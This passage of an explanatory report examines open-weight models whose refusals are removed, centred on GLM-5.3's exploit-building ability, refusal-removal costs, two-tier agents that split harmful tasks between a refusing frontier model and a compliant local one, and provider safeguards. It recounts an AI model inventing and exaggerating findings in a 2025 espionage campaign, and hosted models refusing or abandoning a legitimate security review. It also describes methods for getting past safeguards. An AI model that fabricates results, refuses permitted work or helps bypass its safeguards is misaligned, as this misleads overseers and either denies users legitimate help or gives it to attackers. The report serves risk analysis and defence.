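No one can undo either loss once copies are in circulation. When a provider finds a weakness in a hosted model, it can fix it for every user at once. Z.ai could publish a better-guarded GLM-5.3, but the old copies would keep working. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has an MIT licence, which lets anyone alter it and post the result. If a website deletes a listing, the copies people have already downloaded are unaffected.

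A released model's refusals also have to withstand techniques that nobody has invented yet. Time helps defenders as software makers gradually fix the flaws that an old model can find, but it helps less with knowledge that doesn't go out of date, such as how to make a poison.

### Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders. On September 29, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model anyone could download now had similar abilities.

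*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises results from two sets of tasks. On ExploitBench, models had to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, which involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GLM-5.2 both scored zero.

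Anthropic interprets the rise from zero to four successes in a hundred as crossing a threshold. That result is weak evidence on its own, but two longer sessions support the interpretation. In one, GLM-5.3 examined a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other, GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

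Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a competing model, got a similar result with Firefox. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites this result but notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, because the attacker still has to get people to visit the page that contains it.

CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3 sounds less alarming. According to Vonk, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, a related test, where the best was 44.4%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

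The two assessments agree more than their numbers suggest. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, with a model announced in April. Rough equality between them is about what you would expect from a four-month lag. Both assessments tested the American models with their safeguards off, so they compare the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public can get them to do.

#### How well the refusals held

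GLM-5.3 refuses when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways to get around this in a simulated setting, with 50 trials for each variant, and the model complied in 64% to 100% of them. Safeguarded Claude models withstood the attacks tried on them, but Vonk points out that Anthropic could try only one of the three, because the other two need access that a hosted service doesn't give. The difference in results therefore reflects hosting as much as how well each company trained its model to refuse.

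One of the three was removing the refusals from the weights. This took Anthropic about 2,200 hours on data-centre GPUs, or roughly $4,400. The widely quoted $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done it before, which would need about 600 hours. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards.

Most people don't need to spend even $1,200, because they can download a model that one team has already paid to modify. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the weights' release.

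The hardware is a bigger obstacle, because GLM-5.3 needs data-centre machines. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the Flash version's size as 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would need three of Nvidia's H200 chips. Anthropic's figures imply a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, or $6 an hour for all three. Vonk concludes that people who once needed a place in a vetted access programme to get this level of ability can now get it by renting hardware.

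### What removal costs the operator

Removing a model's refusals appears to have little effect on its abilities. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 did no worse on science questions than the original. According to Gizmodo, a company that sells GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed says the model's reasoning, coding and agent skills are unchanged. This is the seller's own claim, but it is consistent with Anthropic's result.

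A test of science questions could miss a loss that matters in an agent, because the risk of a mistake accumulates over a long task. Consider a hypothetical task of 200 tool calls that a single serious mistake would ruin. An agent with a 0.1% chance of such a mistake on each call finishes 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, of its tasks. If altering the weights raises that chance to 0.3%, it finishes 55%. Most question-and-answer tests would not detect a change of 0.2 percentage points, so an operator should test an altered model on whole tasks before trusting it.

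Refusals also protect the operator. An agent may read a planted instruction to send out passwords or delete backups, and a model trained to refuse such requests may refuse it. An unrestricted model has probably lost part of this protection. GLM-5.2 did well against prompt injection in CAISI's test, but the test used the unaltered model, and the results may not carry over to altered copies.

Removing a model's guardrails can also change its manner. Samuel Hunter studies terrorism at NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, Hunter says that some abliterated models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. Hunter worries more about the effect on isolated people than about the information itself. A planner or executor with the same habit would be less useful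 even for lawful work, because it would rarely object to a bad idea.

Removing the refusals would not help the programmer with the failing invoice tests, because nothing in the job would trigger a refusal. It would also make the agent slightly more vulnerable to harmful instructions in what it reads.

### Who uses unrestricted models

Unrestricted models are easy to find. In May 2026, WYSU reported that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE found that abliterated models outnumber those whose guardrails were removed in other ways. New tools have made guardrails much easier to remove. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says removing them used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now run an unrestricted model.

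Schwartz's $400 laptop, at the opposite end of the range from Anthropic's data-centre chips, can run only a small model, well below GLM-5.3's level. Almost anyone can therefore run a small unrestricted model, while models that can build exploits are mostly limited to people with some money and skill.

The Hugging Face figure counts listings, which is a poor measure of how much people use the models. People often upload one model in many sizes and degrees of compression, so a popular model can account for dozens of listings. Downloads would be a better but imperfect measure, since one person may download a model ten times and another may download it once and share it with a company. Like listings, download counts also don't show what people do with the model.

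The evidence on how people use models without guardrails is anecdotal. WYSU found several accounts on X whose owners said they used abliterated models to make pornography. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted help with scam calls and another recommended a tool for removing refusals, according to Alice.

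These cases show that some people with criminal aims know about unrestricted models and want them, but not how many succeed or how much the model helped. The chat-room claim may be a boast. The sample is skewed toward dangerous uses, because Alice and the Counter Extremism Project look for dangerous behaviour as part of their work, and people with dull or lawful uses have little reason to post about them. It could also understate criminal use, since careful criminals wouldn't post either.

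The evidence is missing because the models run locally. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with the September 2026 revelation that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Claude is a hosted model, so its provider has records to inspect. If someone did the same with a model on a private server, no provider would have a record of it.

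Evidence of larger-scale harm is just as hard to interpret. Lambert wrote in early October that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", then became known. At the end of the month, Lambert said he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

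The quiet September and the busy October are both weak evidence. A month is a short time to watch for attacks, and attackers try to avoid notice. Defenders often find the flaws that get published, and publication doesn't show which model they used, which could have been a hosted one.

### The case for models that refuse less

People who defend computer systems have the most concrete complaint. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes how Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng sought a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent his team had just released. The team first tried Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in their makers' own coding harnesses. One stopped work early, and the other tried to hand over to a less capable model. The team then completed the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

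Ng argues that refusing such requests has no security benefit. The code belonged to his team, and it was better for them to find any flaws than for an attacker to find them. Since attackers already have AI agents that find flaws quickly, a refusal slows down only the people who follow the rules. Ng says several security officers have told his team they share this frustration, and Hugging Face also turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models wouldn't help it during a security incident.

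Vetted access programmes only partly answer this complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploit work. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams, who are less likely to be accepted, should also have access to advanced defensive tools. Many of them maintain software that large companies depend on.

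Other professionals need a model that will imitate someone dangerous. WYSU mentions investigators who use unrestricted models to catch criminals, and police who might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. AISI lists several kinds of AI safety research among the benefits of open weights. For instance, researchers measuring how much a model could help an attacker need a version that doesn't refuse the test requests.

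Private users can also have lawful reasons to want a model without guardrails. A crime novelist may want a believable poisoning, and a nurse may need a direct answer about lethal doses. Models are trained to refuse using examples, so they also refuse some innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained about this when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. With a hosted model, the novelist and the nurse would also have to explain themselves to a company that records the conversation.

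Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals use them because criminals use tools. He objects to "this very small set of entities" that decide what is acceptable. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he says, they will keep their power permanently.

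Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, makes a milder version of this point in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). She argues that open models, above all, keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

### How strong that case is

Most of these arguments support open weights, or fewer mistaken refusals, better than they support removing refusals altogether. Ng's team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone had altered them. CAISI's tests showed that the unaltered GLM-5.2 already helps with exploit work and mostly refuses only openly malicious requests, which security work seldom involves. Switching from GLM-5.2 to an unrestricted copy therefore helps a defender much less than it helps someone with openly malicious aims.

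That reply works less well for the other groups. A researcher measuring the worst a model can do needs one that doesn't refuse, as does an investigator who wants it to imitate a criminal convincingly. But both usually work for institutions that could get supervised access. The novelist and the nurse couldn't get that access, so the best answer for them is a model that refuses less often by mistake. Developers have a commercial reason to build one, because mistaken refusals annoy customers.

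Weidmann's comparison with search engines fits a chatbot better than an agent. Someone who finds a page about software flaws through a search engine still has to understand it and do the work. GLM-5.3 found the flaws and built the attack itself, with under an hour of human attention. A model that does the work as well as providing the information helps people who couldn't have used the information on their own.

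His point about power is harder to answer. A downloaded model that keeps its refusals still follows its developer's idea of what is acceptable, and the developer may be a foreign company or answer to a government. But the power that GLM-5.3 offers goes first to those who can pay for data-centre hardware, who are hardly powerless. The freedom to use a model without refusals can also harm other people, such as patients whose hospital is hit by a cyberattack.

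It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from a widely available hacking model. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help both. Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, before comparable models were public. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, but finding one helps a defender only once somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. This favours a delay between restricted and open access, but doesn't establish how long the delay should be.

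Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Z.ai and Ng promote open products, and Alice sells protection against misuse. The measurements are more useful than the conclusions each party draws from them.

### What developers can do before release

Any protection has to be in place before the weights are public. Developers can delay the release, make the refusals harder to remove, or keep the model from learning dangerous skills.

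#### Testing and delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported at the launch. Anthropic later wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that both accounts can be true, because the refusals Z.ai strengthened could still be removed.

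Delaying the release of the weights gives defenders time to use the hosted version to find and fix flaws. Two weeks is short for that, given how long many organisations take to install updates. The testing is more useful if the developer is willing to change the model or keep the weights private after a bad result.

#### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance means training a model so that removing its refusals takes more work or damages its abilities. A sensible measure is how much compute it takes to reduce refusals to some low level while keeping the model as capable as before. For the published GLM-5.3, that is between 600 and 2,200 GPU-hours, depending on the team's experience.

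The developer has to finalise its defence by the day of release, while attackers can experiment in private for as long as they like, and once one of them succeeds and shares the altered model, anyone can use it. Suppose a better method made GLM-5.3 ten times as expensive to alter. An experienced team would then pay about $12,000, or $12 per person if a thousand downloaders split the cost. That would deter some hobbyists, but it wouldn't stop a criminal group or a company that sells altered models. To make a real difference, the cost would have to approach that of training a comparable model from scratch.

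#### Filtering the training data

Removing refusals works so well because the model still has the abilities they were blocking. Data filtering aims to stop those abilities from forming. The developer uses software to score each training document for dangerous content, such as weapons methods or attack code, drops those above a chosen score, and trains the model on the rest. The model then has no hidden skill to uncover, so anyone who wants that skill has to collect the missing material and train the model on it.

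WYSU reports early research in which filtering out material on biological weapons made models less likely to give harmful answers. The cut-off score is a compromise, however, because a strict filter also removes text that doctors and security staff need, while a loose one lets dangerous material through. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government, warns that the features that make AI useful in medicine or research can also be used to cause harm.

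Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent test of filtering training data to reduce a model's hacking skills. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by the previous model, Kimi K3.

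Filtering prevented only about a sixth of the score increase from the new training. The score rose by 48 points with the filter and would have risen by 57.5 without it. The filter looks more effective when measured by failures, because it doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can usually try again, and a model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful.

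So much of the skill probably survived for two reasons. First, building an exploit draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Second, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. The filter presumably covered only this later stage, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking would have stayed in the weights. Knowledge of biological weapons may be easier to filter, because it depends more on specific facts and less on a general skill that developers want to keep.

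Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until the weights came out in November. In AISI's later test, the filtered model still matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5, though neither completed the hardest network. A filtered open-weight model can therefore still match an ability that was closely guarded about six months earlier. Moonshot released only the filtered version, so the test can't show how much better an unfiltered one would have done.

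Filtering also protects less once the model is part of an agent. A chatbot that never learned a technique has to work it out, but an agent with a web search tool can look it up and follow the instructions it finds. A two-tier agent can also send the question to its frontier model, though that request, unlike a web search, is subject to the provider's safeguards.

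## What the frontier model adds and what its provider can see

A two-tier agent sends only part of its work to the frontier model. The provider's safeguards apply to that part, and the provider has to judge the whole task from it. How much harm the safeguards can prevent depends on what the requests contain and how much of the task the local model could have done without the frontier model's answers.

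### What leaves the operator's machine

What the provider receives depends on the design of the agent.

| Design | Provider receives | Stays on the operator's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Remote planner, local workers | The question and the workers' short answers | The documents |
| Planner and executor team | The goal and any progress reports | Tool calls and results left out of the reports |
| Advisor, whole record | Instructions and all tool results so far | Everything the executor does after the last call |
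| Advisor, short description | A summary and a few selected lines | The rest of the record |
| Cloud-written program | The request and any error reports | The user's data and the program's actions |
| Escalation | The situation, the shared memory and each action the cloud model chooses | Details of the local model's own stretches of work |

The provider also knows which account sent each request and when. In most designs it doesn't know what the agent did with the reply. The main exception is escalation, where the cloud model chooses the actions and so has to see their results.

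In the invoice example, the provider could not tell from its logs whether the local model followed the two plans or whether the programmer had any right to change the code.

The provider may keep what it receives. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists mandatory 30-day retention for all traffic to Claude Fable 5. An operator who chose a local model for privacy should assume that anything the harness sends out will stay on someone else's servers for at least a month.

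### When a planner can refuse

A frontier model can refuse a harmful task only if the request shows that the task is harmful. A planner usually learns the goal, because it needs the goal to write a sensible plan. An advisor that receives only one error message may have no reason to refuse, since an honest programmer could have sent the same message.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who did state the goal. In October 2025 the user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

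The user's other reports described a much larger effort that had hundreds of staff and ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own machines. People rather than a harness seem to have moved the work between models, so this was not a two-tier agent. Like a planner's provider, though, OpenAI could still withhold its own model's help, and it learned what happened next only because the user came back. The campaign had little effect. The posts OpenAI found had almost no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on one art site had 108 views. There is no way to tell whether a plan from ChatGPT would have improved these results.

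Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, measured how much a planner's refusal matters. They wrote 30 harmful scenarios, including data theft, fraud and sabotage, and ran each three times in several arrangements. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned and GPT-4o-mini executed. The executor complied 6.3% of the time when the planner refused and 78.6% of the time when the planner produced steps. It complied 64.4% of the time when it received the same requests directly, with no planner.

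The planner therefore protected people mainly by refusing. It may not have made the executor more compliant in the other cases, despite the higher compliance rate, because it presumably wrote steps for the scenarios that looked most innocent, and the executor might have accepted more of those anyway. A simple change to the instructions could make executors that still have their guardrails safer. Compliance fell sharply when the instructions told the executor to evaluate the task independently, instead of telling it that the planner had approved the task.

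Liu and colleagues tested small hosted models without tools, so the figures measure the models' willingness to comply, not what an agent would achieve. The AI judge used for scoring gave compliance rates 13 to 28 percentage points higher than two other AI judges did. All three ranked the arrangements in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

The 6.3% figure would probably be much higher in a two-tier agent with an unrestricted executor, because GPT-4o-mini also refused some requests. If the planner refused, the local model would have no plan but could still attempt the task.

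The operator's choice of how much context to send therefore affects both privacy and safety. Sending the whole record exposes more of the operator's data to the provider but gives the provider a better chance of recognising a harmful task. A short description protects an honest operator's data but also gives the provider very little information about a dishonest one.

### Two models that are safe only separately

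A frontier model may refuse a harmful task that it could do, while an unrestricted local model may attempt the task but lack the skill to complete it. A safety test that examines one model at a time would pass both, even though they may be able to complete the task together.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states this formally. Let cl(X) be everything a system can achieve by combining the abilities in X. Let u₁ be the skill to do the hard part of a task, u₂ the willingness to do the harmful part, and f the forbidden result. Then it is possible that

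f ∉ cl({u₁}) and f ∉ cl({u₂}), but f ∈ cl({u₁, u₂}).

The two abilities lead to the forbidden result only in combination, so a developer who checks each component separately can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. Spera, who works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on a related method, acknowledges that the underlying math is not new. Security engineers have worried for decades about permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

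The proof shows that such pairs can exist, not that they are common. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs of ordinary tasks that used several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Combinations are therefore a normal part of agent work, but the tasks were harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

#### The original experiment

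The first experimental evidence came from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The main task was to write useful code containing a deliberate security flaw, which someone could slip into a shared software project and exploit later. The test set had 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 examples.

The frontier models were Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The weaker models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral. The researchers tested every pairing of a frontier model with a weaker one. They also gave each model the whole task alone, once in a single request and once in stages. The staged test matters because working in stages might have improved the results even without a second model.

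An output counted as a success if the code worked and contained the requested flaw. On its own, Claude 3 Opus scored zero in both tests. The table shows each weaker model's better result on its own and its result with Opus.

| Weaker model | Alone (%) | With Claude 3 Opus (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
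| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 31.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The best-known result is the 43% success rate for Llama 2 70B with Opus, against about 3% or less for either model alone. On their own, the Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the weaker models nearly always answered but often produced code that didn't do the job. Jones and colleagues also found that pairs had higher success rates in making explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative posts.

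The experiment has clear limits. Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions, at about the level of an advanced programming class, and GPT-4 judged the answers because having experts check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. A biased judge could easily shift a result by several points, but it is unlikely to have turned 3% into 43%. The age of the models is a bigger problem, since all of them are far behind today's. The test shows that a pair can produce a harmful piece of code that neither model would produce alone. It doesn't show that a pair can carry out an attack, because none of the models acted as an agent.

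*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) found that a frontier model's harmless-looking outputs can increase an open-weight model's ability to do harm. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proved that a provider that sees only requests cannot always tell which of them belong to a harmful task.

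### How much the planner still adds

The gain column in the table measures uplift, meaning how much more the pair can do than the better of its two members:

uplift = P(pair) − max(P(local alone), P(frontier alone)).

When the frontier model refuses a harmful task, its success rate alone is close to zero, so the uplift depends on how well the local model does alone. A local model that can already do the task has little to gain. Mixtral, for example, had the best score of any model working alone and gained only 6 points from Opus, which could be chance given the margins of error. With Claude 3 Haiku as its partner, it did slightly worse than alone.

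Jones and colleagues expected the misuse of combined models to become a bigger problem as both kinds of model improve. Pairs will probably succeed more often, but the frontier model's contribution won't necessarily grow. If an open-weight model can do the whole task, the risk depends mainly on the decision to release its weights, and a refusal by another company's hosted model makes little difference.

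Open-weight models are already close to frontier models on some dangerous subjects. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI tests from August 2025 in which the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below its best closed model on practical knowledge for biological work. The best models were within five points of an estimate for human experts. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reported in September 2026 that open-weight models were behind the frontier on simulated tasks involving intelligence and weapons, but often still reached worrying levels.

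Knowledge tests probably understate what a frontier planner can add, because the largest gaps between open and closed models are on long tasks. An operator with a desktop computer has more to gain than one with a rack of servers, because models that run on a desktop are much weaker than GLM-5.3.

However, a plan helps only if the executor can carry it out. Jiang and colleagues found that a better planner added nothing on work where the executor was the weak point. Similarly, Llama 2 13B reached only 4% even with help from Opus. The argument from combined models is therefore strongest for a local model that is competent but not excellent, on a task whose hardest part looks harmless.

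*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond what closed models already pose. It is also unclear what hosted models add to open-weight ones. Repeating the 2024 experiment with current models and whole agent tasks instead of short scripts would help answer both questions.

### Testing models in pairs

Developers usually test a model by itself before release. Jones and colleagues recommend that they also test it in combination with other models, and keep testing for as long as it is available, because another developer's new release can make an old model more dangerous. For example, a hosted model that was harmless when paired with Llama 2 might be dangerous when paired with GLM-5.3.

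Results for single models are a poor guide to results for pairs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked the safest of the four executors when it received openly harmful requests directly, complying with 8.9% of them. With a Claude planner and requests whose purpose was less obvious, it complied with 38.9%, the largest increase of the four. Liu and colleagues therefore want safety reports to include the exact pairing and, separately, the planner's refusal rate.

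Testing every pair would be difficult because there are so many. Ten hosted models and twenty open-weight models make 200 pairs, and every new hosted model adds twenty more. Even with only four models, Liu and colleagues did not test every combination of planner and executor.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes matching the amount of testing to each open-weight release's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already get. This would be judged by comparing the release with existing tools and closed models. A release beyond the closed frontier would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One at the frontier would need standard tests, and one well below it only a simplified evaluation. Set events would trigger a new evaluation later.

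That ranking could miss dangerous pairs, though it makes sense for models that work alone. Llama 2 70B was far less capable than Claude 3 Opus and nearly harmless by itself on the 2024 test, so it would have qualified for the lowest tier. Yet it gained more from a frontier partner than any other model did. Briefly testing lowest-tier models with a frontier partner would fix this with modest effort.

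The provider of the hosted model is in the best position to run such tests. It can download any open-weight model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't know what hosted models will exist a year after release. A provider could keep a small panel of open-weight models, perhaps the strongest one for each size of hardware, and measure four things on the same tasks:

1. the local model's success alone
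2. the hosted model's success alone, with its safeguards on
3. the success of the two together
4. the local model's success with the best open-weight planner instead.

The fourth measurement shows how much of the uplift depends on the hosted model. If an open-weight planner does just as well, tighter safeguards on the hosted model will inconvenience its customers and barely slow an attacker. The provider has a reason to tighten them if its model plans much better, but doing so is still hard because the requests that help the pair may be ones that honest customers send every day.

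### What providers check and what it costs

Providers now combine several safeguards that check the request, the account or the person behind it. Each can catch some misuse of a two-tier agent but also has drawbacks for honest users.

#### Classifiers

A classifier can block a request or pass it to another model. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it hands certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying models to a less capable model. Forrester identifies the fallback as Claude Opus 4.8 and gives Anthropic's estimate that it takes over in under 5% of sessions. A two-tier agent that requests a plan from the frontier model may therefore receive one from a weaker model.

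The more requests an agent sends to a hosted model, the more likely a classifier is to block one by mistake. Sun and colleagues treated 0.5% as the largest share of ordinary requests that a usable service could block. If wrong blocks occurred at random at that rate, an agent that sent 200 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one, compared with 1% for a two-tier agent that sent two. In practice, wrong blocks cluster around sensitive subjects, so they would be common for a security team and very rare for a bookkeeper.

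Sending the frontier model few requests also makes misuse harder to catch, since an agent that sends only two gives the provider's classifier only two chances to detect it. Blocking every request that might be part of a harmful task would mostly cut off legitimate programmers and chemists, because parts of harmful tasks often look like ordinary programming or chemistry. A blocked attacker could switch to an open-weight planner and would lose only the difference in quality between the two models.

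Classifiers also work only where the provider turns them on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The public's conversations were not involved, but the case shows that a safeguard can have a large gap for months, even at a company that promotes its safety work.

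#### Account review

Reviewing an account's requests over days or weeks can reveal a task that no single request shows. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Most of these bans probably had nothing to do with serious attacks, since the company also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from unsupported countries. A separate Anthropic study covered 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

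Neither number measures how much harm the bans prevented. A banned user may open another account, change providers or switch to a local model. Review also requires the provider to keep customers' requests and sometimes have people read them, which is a drawback for a law firm or a hospital.

When a provider reviews an account, it assumes that the account belongs to the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole customers' access keys and used them for their own attacks. The activity appeared to come from the customers, who also paid for it. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. An honest operator therefore needs to protect the key in a two-tier agent's harness as carefully as a bank password.

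#### Identity checks and trusted access

Providers use identity checks to give some customers more access than the public gets. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group that passed stronger checks could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as authorised attacks on clients' systems.

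OpenAI illustrates the difference with a defender who wants a working demonstration of a published flaw to test a fix. The default model blocks the request or offers a safer substitute, while the version for verified defenders builds the demonstration. An ordinary customer with the same honest purpose doesn't get that help. Refusals like this led Andrew Ng's team to use open-weight models for its security review.

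These programmes also show that the public models often refuse tasks they are able to do. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders. The frontier model in a two-tier agent may therefore be far more capable of dangerous tasks than its public behaviour suggests.

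Applicants give up anonymity and take on extra work. OpenAI requires individuals with the most permissive access to use logins that resist phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company uses strong identity checks and wants legitimate users, large and small, to qualify.

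For two-tier agents, identity checks are useful mainly because they help a provider connect requests from the same customer. Sun and colleagues list three of the few things that could overcome the limits of watching requests alone: reliable linking of identities, permissions limited to a particular job, and control over how people use the outputs. A provider has little control over outputs once they reach a local model, so it has to rely mostly on identity and permissions.

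### What a provider could see in the 2025 espionage case

The clearest example of these safeguards at work involves an agent that ran almost entirely on a hosted model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how what Anthropic believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

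Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, and sorted stolen data by value. The human attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

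The model's trained refusals did not stop the campaign, but account monitoring eventually detected it in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for hacking.

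Anthropic could do all this because the hosted model carried out the attack. The requests contained the targets, the tool results and the stolen data, so investigators could estimate Claude's share of the work and knew whom to warn. The bans also cut the attackers off from that model. Detection still came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. The only detailed account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

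If a local model had done the same work with a frontier model as its advisor, the provider would have received far fewer requests and, depending on the harness, few or no tool results. The provider might still have detected the campaign from planning requests that named a target or stated the aim, but it probably couldn't have told which intrusions succeeded. A ban would have removed the advisor while the local model kept running.

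Providers' reports can't show how often this happens. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the 2025 group's way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Those investigations began with activity on Claude, so they would miss attackers who did nearly everything locally. Anthropic also says that it can't observe influence campaigns once they go live, and relies on public reporting and other companies' data after that.

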